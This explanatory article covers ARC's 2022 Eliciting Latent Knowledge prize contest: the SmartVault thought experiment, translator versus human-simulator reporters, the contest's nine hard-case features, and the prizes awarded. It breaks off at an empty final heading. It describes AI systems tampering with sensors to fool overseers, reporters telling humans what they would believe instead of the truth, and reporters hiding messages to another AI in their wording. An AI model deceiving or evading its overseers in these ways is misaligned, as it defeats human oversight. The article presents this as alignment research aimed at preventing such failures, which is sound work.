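# The 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize contest and its results

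## What problem did the contest pose?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The problem is how to get a model to report a fact it has worked out when the people using it cannot check that fact and can only reward answers they believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organization, posed the problem in a December 2021 report. It then offered prizes for solutions in January and February 2022 and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*.

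### A vault, a diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is a predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks for the actions whose predicted footage this model rates highest, and the vault carries out the actions it finds.

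Many of these action sequences are far too complicated for a human to follow, so the raters can judge only the footage. If one sequence stops the thief and another lets the thief hang a screen in front of the lens and leave with the diamond, the footage looks the same and earns the same rating. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has the thief tape a photograph over the camera. The AI helps because training rewarded good-looking footage, not because the thief outwitted it. In an earlier version of the story, from Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the AI changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that no human understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

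Christiano and colleagues thought installing more cameras was sensible but would not rely on it. Extra sensors might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and an owner who keeps adding them is in an arms race with their own security system. The researchers wanted instead to ask the predictor what happened.

This makes sense only if the predictor has the answer inside it. The argument that it does is that the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and the camera will do so because of the screen, so the screen must figure in the computation behind the forecast. The predictor's latent state is the set of internal values it computes on the way to its output, and its "latent knowledge" is whatever that state reflects about the world. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and worked with informal signs of it, chiefly that some feature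 of the computation tracks the fact in question and that this improves the predictor's forecasts. They also kept to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and did not ask the AI to explain things for which humans have no concepts.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter is the component that answers questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output attached to the predictor that reads the latent state and a question and produces an answer. The obvious way to train it is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that humans can follow everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching the humans' answers. A reporter trained on these easy cases might continue to answer truthfully in harder cases that humans can't follow.

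Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The human simulator ignores most of that information and answers with what a human would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. Four cases compare their answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
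|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a crooked screen, in plain view, and takes the diamond | An obvious picture of a diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen, undetected, and takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

Only the first three cases can go into a trustworthy training set, and the two reporters give the same answers in all three. The fourth case matters most, but nobody can label it correctly because the theft is undetectable.

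Let $H(x)$ be the human's answer in case $x$, and let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the answers of the direct translator and the human simulator. The loss is the fraction of training cases in which the reporter's answer differs from $H(x)$. If the humans label every training case correctly, then $T(x)=S(x)=H(x)$ and both reporters have a loss of zero. If the humans get a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels wrong, the translator still answers truthfully and has a loss of $\epsilon$, while the simulator copies the humans' mistakes and has a loss of zero, so training favors the simulator.

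Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside the dirty data and worried more about the tie. They thought the data problem could be fixed, for instance by penalizing only answers that a human confidently judges wrong, or by finding a reporter that learns from few examples. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

### Two models of one world

To specify exactly what each reporter does, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the inside of the predictor as a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows record how the probabilities of one variable depend on another. A node might stand for the voltage on a wire or the presence of a diamond. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the footage so far, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the later footage. The human also has a Bayes net,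 with different nodes, and fills it in after seeing the actions and both stretches of footage.

The direct translator treats each of the human's nodes as a function of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match, which gives what the human *should* believe. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions, then does the human's own inference from there, so it gives what the human *would* believe.

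Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that no real neural network is this tidy. But they argued that some of a network's reasoning might well resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that a training method that fails in the tidy case is unlikely to work in a messier one.

The two sets of nodes differ because the predictor and the human divide the same world into different concepts, a problem called ontology mismatch. In *ARC's first technical report*, the notice announcing the work, ARC called learning to map between the two models the core difficulty. The textbook example is an AI that represents the world as atoms where humans think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this example useful but didn't expect it to come true. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which a model predicts well using structures that no human would recognize as concepts.

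They used this picture to test whether better data would break the tie between reporters. They first considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and supply the labels. For example, out of a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9. An observer checks 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and declares the diamond safe. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer and is penalized. But a reporter that does the best inference possible within human concepts in effect checks all hundred flaws, so it matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor itself has caught the trick. It fails only later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on facts about transistors that no human knows.

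One proposal was to give the humans more knowledge by having AI assistants do science and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues argued that this could fail even if the assistants were honest. The predictor acquires its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, and explaining that knowledge to people may take more computation than acquiring it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a method that requires only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, since developers might otherwise skip it. Within that limit, people may be unable to learn some of what the predictor has learned.

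The last attempt of this kind used imitative generalization, a proposed technique that searches for the changes to the human's model that would most improve its predictions. The mismatch is a direct problem for this technique because the best predictive model might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". The humans could then make excellent predictions but would still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

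### Why simplicity and speed can favour the wrong reporter

Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so the data cannot distinguish between them. One way to choose between them is to add a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss that favours one kind of model over another regardless of their answers. Training then selects the reporter with the smaller extra term.

Penalizing complexity can favor a translator when the predictor is small but a human simulator as the predictor grows. A simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a method for reasoning with it, whereas a translator only needs to record where each human concept sits in the predictor. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Each layer added between the predictor's concepts and the human's (molecules, then atoms, then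 fields) can make the translation longer, with no obvious limit. Past some point the simulator is simpler, even if the reporter answers only a single question. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the physics example isn't realistic and can't continue forever, but they thought that translation might already be complex for existing networks.

They worked through the argument in a toy universe, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this universe see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that drifts diagonally.

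To find such an object, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how objects behave, which also takes more space as objects get larger but, according to the authors, less than proportionally. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore the longer program. It can also be slower, because it must check the pattern cell by cell while the simulator uses coarse counts. These growth rates are partly assumed rather than proven, but the breaker only needs them to be free of contradictions.

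A penalty on computation time works better. The translator may be able to reuse the hard inference that the predictor has already done in its own Bayes net, while the simulator must do inference in the human's net from scratch. But size is again a problem, because if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes and an answer depends on a large share of them, even a trivial operation on each node adds up to a lot of computation.

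The designer could try to make the simulator's work grow too, by asking questions that are hard to answer by reasoning from the footage. Some inference problems are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator may fail on these too, in which case they would not separate the two. The simulator only needs to match the translator on the questions that come up in training, and these may be easy. Christiano and colleagues considered this a weaker counterexample than their others. They could not rule out a clever set of questions for which translation reliably takes less work, and they left the problem open.

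### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

These exchanges all follow one procedure. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a test case, which is one way the world and the predictor could be. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the scenario is incoherent. The breaker has to find another case if that argument succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later commentary, likens this to the ordinary method of philosophy.

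Objections sometimes show that a scenario is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano told a story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, then noticed that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. However, he could replace the atoms with a simpler but alien set of concepts, and the problem raised by the original story returned.

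Christiano and colleagues required a breaker to present a case in which the model understands the question, has the information to answer correctly, and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

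The breaker can defeat a strategy with one coherent case in which it fails, however improbable that case is. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard mainly because they feared running out of time. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well up to human level and fail soon after, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. They also considered the standard practical, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run a single experiment, and simple imaginary cases are easier to reason about than real networks.

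Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the failures they were working on might never arise. The Alignment Research Center repeated the point when it opened the contest, telling entrants in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample in this game therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it isn't evidence that the strategy would fail on an actual system.

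The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in its call for entries that, for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues also tried penalizing reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation, reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors, and reporters whose answers are inconsistent across inputs. They found a counterexample to each, though they called their case against the consistency checks "very far from watertight". An appendix listed further ideas without clear counterexamples, which they described as less concrete.

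ARC still thought the problem might be solvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies, and it offered to pay other people to explore the rest.

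## What did an entry have to do to win?

An entry could win money without solving ELK. In its call for entries, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the test case to make the strategy fail. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard. It reserved $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

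ARC also offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that brought a new counterexample or clarified some part of the problem. It rewarded known ideas because it wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to work on it. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire.

### Nine features of a hard case

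ARC condensed its counterexamples into nine features. An entry had to work when all nine held at once, or explain why some were impossible or contradicted each other. The "human's net" in this list covers everything people could learn with the AI assistants they can afford to train.

| Feature of the hard case | What an entrant could not rely on |
|---|---|
| 1. Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complex | The direct translator being the simpler reporter |
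| 2. The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin | The human simulator being too complex to learn |
| 3. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and a single human concept can depend on a fixed share of it | The direct translator being the faster reporter |
| 4. The human simulator can answer cheaply and still match the translator on every question a human interrogator thinks of | Hard questions slowing the simulator down |
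| 5. A model can sometimes work out what the human will believe before it works out the truth | The translator needing only the early stages of the computation |
| 6. The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human's net | The translator revealing more about the predictor than the simulator does |
| 7. The predictor can foresee tampering where nothing looks suspicious to the human | Humans noticing every theft |
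| 8. After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it | Later checks and experiments |
| 9. Undetectable tampering may share nothing that a human can recognize with detectable tampering | Spotting hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering |

Features 1 to 4 repeat the arguments about simplicity and speed from ARC's report. Those arguments don't rule out that an entrant could find a trick for generating questions that slow the simulator down.

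Feature 5 counters the proposal to penalize reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor may compute what the human will believe before it computes what happened to the diamond. The penalty is meant to fall on a simulator, which seems to have to wait until the predictor has computed whether the footage reveals the theft. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. But if the predictor computes early that somebody has replaced the camera feed with a recording, it can already forecast the human's belief, and it may not yet have computed whether the diamond is still there.

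Feature 6 blocks a proposal to select reporters by how much they shorten the description of the predictor. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the predictor, and a certain reporter gives consistent answers with only eight possible predictors. Given that reporter, identifying the right predictor takes only 3 more bits, since $2^3=8$, which saves 997 bits. Proponents hoped that a translator would save more than a simulator, because its answers depend on more of the predictor's reasoning, and that training could select for the saving. But a simulator that also stores a copy of the whole predictor saves all 1,000 bits. The copy takes little space when the predictor has a short description, as when a few physical laws generate an enormous simulation.

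The Alignment Research Center also warned entrants that the breaker's favorite move was to suppose that the model does exactly what minimizes the entrant's loss function. The entrant then had to explain why the model wouldn't learn to do that, or why the strategy works even if it does. In the comments under the call, an organizer illustrated how strict this was with a giant barrel of possible reporters. Training draws reporters from the barrel at random, throws back any that make a mistake, and keeps the first that makes none. If that reporter could be a human simulator, the entrant has to argue that real training would not find it.

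### Hypothetical sensors and other early proposals

The last features in the list address proposals made before the contest opened. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied to those proposals in a separate post, *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which restated ideas from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and others. Most involved giving the human a better view of the vault.

The simplest approach was to hold some sensors back. The owner installs extra cameras or microphones, never trains the predictor on them, and shows their readings to the humans who label the data. ARC worried that training would produce a better-informed human simulator, one that predicts the readings of every sensor and answers as a human would after seeing them all. The AI might detect the extra sensors or infer their positions from the owner's past behavior. Even if it couldn't tell whether a sensor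 existed, it could predict the reading and answer as a human who had seen it would.

The "hypothetical sensors" proposal tried to avoid this by making the number of sensors practically unlimited. During training, the owner places a sensor at a random position and orientation, described by six numbers, and trains the predictor to forecast the reading from those numbers. The predictor can then forecast what a sensor would show anywhere in the vault, including places where nobody ever put one. The humans look at many of these forecasts, since a thief who can fool one camera may not be able to fool them all. In a more ambitious version, the owner describes the sensor in ordinary language, and the predictor could forecast the reading of a device that measures whether the AI believes the diamond is present. The proposer wondered whether using language in this way solved the problem or only moved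 it elsewhere.

ARC worried that training didn't determine how the predictor would handle a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, because every sensor in the training cases was real. A predictor that models the world well might infer that someone had entered a false description into the dataset and that something odd was going on, and then forecast accordingly. ARC also worried that giving the intended answer would require the predictor to reason about a physically impossible situation, which no training question had required.

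The other worry was that no sensor would help. ARC imagined tiny machines that take apart everything in the room and replace it with imitations so good that when someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the cracking sound and a yolk. In a less exotic case, the AI might look for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. The correct answer to "what would this sensor have shown?" would then be the tampered reading, because the AI would have tampered with that sensor too.

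An early proposer who had just received a retroactive prize from ARC posted a rebuttal, arguing that a separate AI could write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor. The predictor could then include the construction in the situation it forecasts, so the sensor would no longer appear by magic. Engineers could test the designs beforehand in known scenarios. The proposer also argued that the kinds of possible sensor were finite, since they vary along a limited number of dimensions such as signal type, wavelength, scale and density. Some could combine an intervention with a reading, for instance by sending a bystander into the room and filming what happens to them. A tiny enough sensor ought to detect the tiny machines before they were all active. The proposer asked ARC for a specific example of harm that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect.

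This is a good answer to the worry about nonexistent sensors, because the sensor now has a history that the predictor can follow. It answers the worry about tampering less well. The writer could not think of a way for the machines to escape every sensor, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) required the builder to prove that no such way exists. Feature 8 stayed on the list, and in its contest results ARC again set aside proposals to add or harden sensors, because it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent the tampering.

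Other early proposals relied on experiments carried out after the event. For example, an AI might walk the owner through building an x-ray machine that shows the room to be empty. ARC objected that the instruments recording the experiment, or the actuators carrying it out, might already be compromised. The experiment might also involve new tampering that makes a safe room look suspicious. One fix is to count the steps needed to produce a suspicious reading. If exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch, a low count suggests that tampering has already occurred.

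ARC noted that the comparison can fail if tampering for $10N+100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 to undo, so the comparison catches it. ARC's own example of a failure was an attempt of 1,100 steps that takes 100 to undo, which doesn't quite work because 100 is still fewer than the simple attempt's 200 steps. An attempt of 3,100 steps does show the failure, because it takes 300 steps to undo, which is more than 200 and makes the vault look safer than an untouched one.

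The remaining hope was that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering. A thief who can put any picture in front of the camera could, with a small change to the plan, show an obviously impossible one, so a human might recognize the hidden tampering by its similarity to the visible kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered that a small change can instead make a plan fail. An AI might first install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a fingerprint computed in advance. Changing action 34,279 would then prevent the tampering altogether, leaving no visible version to compare. ARC doubted that anyone had expected the early proposals to survive every counterexample.

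ARC gave retroactive prizes to Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit, added the relevant counterexamples to its list, and required new entries to handle them. During the contest, if several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might describe the idea in a public comment, credit its source and attach a counterexample. Every later entry then had to address that counterexample, so a proposal that would have qualified earlier could fail.

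### Better data and extra cost

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advised entrants that better data alone would probably not solve the problem. It suspected that the loss would have to include a term that depends on the model's structure, not just its answers. Entrants could still propose ways to penalize bad behavior, but ARC said it would hold such proposals to a higher standard. It thought the most likely surprise would be a way to make the loss function computationally hard to game, perhaps with the AI helping to calculate the loss.

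A later theorem supports this advice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Such training might still work most of the time, because the theorem, like ARC's contest, is about certainty. It also doesn't cover strategies that use the model's internals.

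A method that examined the AI's network also failed if it made the predictor worse. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI during training for having concepts that people could recognize in its network, to keep its thinking close to human thinking. ARC's report required a method that added little to the cost of training, and the organizers replied that this proposal broke that requirement. The most efficient way to predict the world might use concepts that no human recognizes. In that case, a developer who left out the extra reward would have a better predictor and could outcompete one who kept it.

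The commenter asked why this objection didn't defeat every proposal, since they all try to replace a fast simulator with a slower translator. The answer was that the reporter accounts for only a small part of the total training compute. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor (an organizer's rough guess), doubling the reporter's compute raises the total by about 9%, from 110% to 120% of the predictor's. In practice, entrants could use more compute for the reporter but had to leave the predictor's training mostly unchanged.

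Other commenters asked whether the problem became easy if cost didn't matter. An organizer guessed that having AI assistants explain everything to people would still fail, though the counterexamples would be stranger and less obvious. A developer willing to give up superhuman ability could more simply train the model to predict what humans would predict, and give those humans as much help as possible. ARC also wanted strategies that worked for nearly any network architecture and a wide range of questions, so a way to find out only where the diamond is would not have been enough.

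### Sending in an entry

To enter, people copied a Google Docs template, shared their copy with ARC with comment access, and allowed ARC to publish the idea under their name. They could send several proposals, but ARC promised only the prize that their best one would have earned and said it might not pay much more.

The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to describe their proposals precisely enough to implement. It would accept a vague idea if the entrant also supplied a new counterexample that ruled out the whole category. Anyone proposing a regularizer was supposed to have at least one concrete case with all nine features in which the regularizer favored the direct translator. Entrants could assume that the original predictor did straightforward inference in some unknown model of the world, but they had to consider whether their own training method would turn the system into one that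 actively looked for ways to lower its loss.

ARC offered to read rough outlines and reply with one of five verdicts, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". It also encouraged people to ask basic questions in public and said it would try to answer them all, but warned that it might run out of time if too many entries arrived.

One completed entry shows what the form asked for. Scott Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, proposed learning a function $F$ that turns the machine's internal states into human ones. Starting from a machine state $s$, there are two ways to reach a human's view of the next moment: let the machine predict and then translate, or translate first and let the human model predict. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two results, training minimizes

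$$\mathrm{Dist}(h_1,h_2)+\lambda\,|U(h_1)-U(h_2)|.$$

$\mathrm{Dist}$ is the length of the shortest path between the two states in the human model, $U$ is how much the human values a state, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $U$.

Viteri then answered ARC's nine features one at a time. He said future learning algorithms would be sophisticated enough to handle arbitrarily complex translation. He argued that the feature about predicting human beliefs early did not apply, since his method learned the translation directly without asking questions. He thought tampering that nothing can reveal would be such an elaborate deception that it would leave the human in a recognizably different state, but he was unsure. He also pointed out a weakness in his method. If both models contain only the states "diamond" and "no diamond", a translation that swaps the two does as well in training as the correct one.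 He assumed that real models have enough connections between states to prevent such ties.

Several of these answers are guesses about how real models behave, which a determined breaker could reject. ARC asked for changes before it was satisfied (the surviving document highlights revisions that Xu requested by email), and it announced Viteri among the winners after the first round. So an entrant evidently did not need a proof for each of the nine features.

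The contest had no firm closing date at first. ARC planned to judge entries as they came in until the end of January, and said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader complained that the possibility of an early close discouraged people from trying. They had other commitments and wanted to spread the work over a couple of weeks, but the contest might end before they finished. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February. An organizer explained in the comments that entries had to arrive before they checked their email on the 16th, usually at about 10 a.m. Pacific time.

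The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two batches, starting with those received before 14 January, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It did not plan to spend time on entries received after 15 February, but invited people with a promising late idea to write to it anyway.

### Where the judges drew the line

A breaker can usually find some objection to a proposal, so in practice the judges had to decide how much more the breaker needed to assume. The Alignment Research Center gave a prize when defeating a proposal took "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" about the world. A proposal could get at most an honorable mention if the breaker could use a counterexample already on the list, or one that needed hardly any new assumption.

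Only some of the entries that rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI won prizes. In the basic version, the reporter can pass messages to the other AI through its choice of words while its answers look ordinary to a human. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so it gave these entries only honorable mentions. Some entrants closed the channels by restricting the wording and checking that the answers agreed with each other. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in its choice of plausible story about the vault. ARC counted this assumption as a real addition and awarded prizes.

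It was less clear whether a prize should go to entrants who proposed penalizing a reporter for the number of the predictor's internal values it reads. ARC's counterexample to these proposals was technically new but had the same structure as one in its report, and ARC admitted that the case was ambiguous. Most of the proposals had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat, so ARC did not have to settle the question.

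When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results, it acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest. It did not say which half had been stricter, or attribute the difference to its rule about newly posted counterexamples, which favored early entrants by design. ARC expected that it had also made plenty of mistakes, apologized for them, and said it did not have time to correct them. It cautioned that many entries without a prize contained interesting ideas, so failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

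## Who won, and how much?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced awards totaling $285,000. It gave $11,000 to people who had proposed ideas before the contest opened and $274,000 to people who entered it. The largest award was $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000 top prize.

### The retroactive awards

When the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center gave $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. These early proposers did not have to meet the contest's standard, and three of the four awards were below its minimum prize of $5,000.

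Dalrymple thought some of his award belonged to Scott Viteri, whose comment he had read before coming up with his own idea. In a reply to the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without the comment. He used the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint reward, to decide what Viteri should get. The rule pays each contributor the average of what they would add when joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

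Dalrymple gave only the result, but the calculation is short. Let the idea be worth 1 with both contributors. Dalrymple alone is then worth a half, and Viteri's comment alone is worth 0, assuming that Viteri would not have gone on to have the idea himself. If Viteri arrives first, he adds nothing. If he arrives second, he raises the total from a half to 1. His average contribution is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0+\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{4}.$$

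Dalrymple suggested that ARC send $1,250, a quarter of his award, to Viteri, and he believed it had done so. Viteri's share depends heavily on the assumption that he wouldn't have had the idea alone. If he had a 20% chance of doing so, the rule would give him 35%.

### The first round

The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid out $70,000. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an entrant called P, who asked to remain anonymous, received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and Hilton and Holly Mandel shared another $5,000 for a joint proposal.

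ARC said it had paid eight people, but this list has only seven. The eighth may be Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* and then entered. ARC said it would have given him $15,000, the second-largest award of the round, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. ARC didn't explain the discrepancy, so it could also be a miscount.

The rules promised little extra money for additional proposals. P's $10,000 prize covered more than one proposal, but Hilton received one award for his own work and a share of another for his work with Mandel.

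### The final tally

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes made up $250,000 of that, averaging about $7,800 each. Roughly one proposal in six won a prize, and 28% won some money if each award went to a single proposal.

These totals almost certainly include the first round, though ARC never said so outright. ARC described them as the totals for a contest that ran from January to February, and five of the seven people it paid in the first round are also on its final list. The top of the range, $20,000, also matches Marks's award. The retroactive awards are probably separate, since Kumar's $3,000 and Maxwell's $2,000 are too small to be prizes and too large to be honorable mentions.

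If the totals do include the first round, subtraction gives the figures for the second.

| | Received before 14 January | Received later | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 | 167 | 197 |
| Prizes | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Prize money | $70,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Average prize | $10,000 | $7,200 | about $7,800 |
| Prizes per 100 proposals | 23 | 15 | 16 |

Early entrants were more likely to win a prize, and their prizes were larger on average. This difference is hard to interpret because ARC's standards had shifted slightly between the two halves, its rules favored early entrants, and the early entries may have been better. The counts are also rough, because ARC called the first 30 proposals "distinct" but didn't say whether it had merged similar ones when it counted 197.

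ARC didn't publish the size of each prize in the second round. But if it kept to multiples of $5,000, as it had in the first, then at least 16 of the contest's 32 prizes were the $5,000 minimum. Thirty-two prizes of $5,000 come to $160,000, which leaves $90,000 for the larger ones. Marks's award used $15,000 of that, and the remaining $75,000 could raise at most 15 other prizes above the minimum.

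ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that it hadn't seen before. At a high level, though, most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the $50,000 prize was only for ideas that were new to it.

The contest was large by the standards of its field. A page on the forum LessWrong, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, describes an earlier prize whose four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners. That makes 17 winners from 99 entries, again about one in six. The page gives the total paid as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. ARC received about twice as many entries in two months as the earlier prize did in all four rounds, and paid out roughly five times as much on either figure.

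### Which ideas won

The Alignment Research Center published a list of names with its final results, grouped under six families of proposals. In the table, a joint proposal counts as one entry.

| What the entrants proposed | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter for being useful to another AI | 16 | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
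| Penalize the reporter for depending on too many of the predictor's internal values | 6 | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Train a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors | 3 | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | 2 | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; P |
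| Require the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world don't cause large changes in its answers | 1 | Sam Marks |
| Use the reporter to define hypothetical changes to the predictor's state | 1 | Abram Demski |

Sixteen of the 29 entries belong to the first family. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

Most of the entries that proposed some version of usefulness to another AI seem to have arrived late. Only two of the 16, Krasheninnikov's and Karnofsky's, came from people whom ARC named in the first round. The other 14 were among the 22 entries on the list from everyone else.

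The prize money may have been spread across the families of ideas differently from the winners' names. ARC published individual amounts only for the first round. Of that round's $70,000, only Krasheninnikov's $10,000 can be traced to the most popular family, assuming his award was for the idea ARC later listed him under. Viteri's $10,000 might belong there too, because ARC's list doesn't place him in any family. Marks earned $20,000 for an idea that no one else is listed under.

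The list is also an imperfect record of who won. It includes Karnofsky twice, although he couldn't receive a prize, and omits Viteri and Mandel, who received money. ARC described a seventh prize-winning strategy without naming anyone for it. In that strategy, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human's model of the world.

Without Karnofsky, the list has 27 entries for 32 prizes. Viteri's award and one of Hilton's two would account for two of the missing five, and the seventh strategy might account for the other three. If each listed entry stands for one prize, the most popular family won between 15 and 20 of the 32 prizes (47% to 63%), and it leads wherever the missing five belong.

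ARC also didn't explicitly call the people on this list prize winners. Simple versions of the most popular idea earned only an honorable mention, so a few of those 16 entries could have received $1,000 each. This seems unlikely, because ARC named nobody under the two families that it discussed purely as honorable mentions, and so apparently left the recipients of the $1,000 awards anonymous.

### Who the winners were

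The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the winners' names without jobs or affiliations, so it is hard to tell from its announcements how much experience they had. One of the four retroactive recipients commented under ARC's call for entries that they had been on LessWrong for about a month and hadn't expected an award. The money made this person want to try harder at the problem, as ARC had hoped.

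Karnofsky had never written machine-learning code of his own or worked through a textbook on the subject, and he estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total before ARC judged his proposals worth $15,000. However, he mentioned in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that he had reviewed a draft of ARC's report and asked many basic questions about it while ARC was still writing. Few other entrants probably had that kind of help, so his result is weak evidence that a complete outsider could have done the same.

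Several others also had a head start. Maxwell and Kumar had received retroactive awards for earlier ideas before they appeared on the final list, where Kumar was part of a team of three. Viteri, who won $10,000 for his own proposal, had earlier written the comment that helped Dalrymple. ARC didn't say how many of the 197 proposals came from people new to the problem, so these cases don't show that newcomers did badly.

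## Which ideas fell short of a prize?

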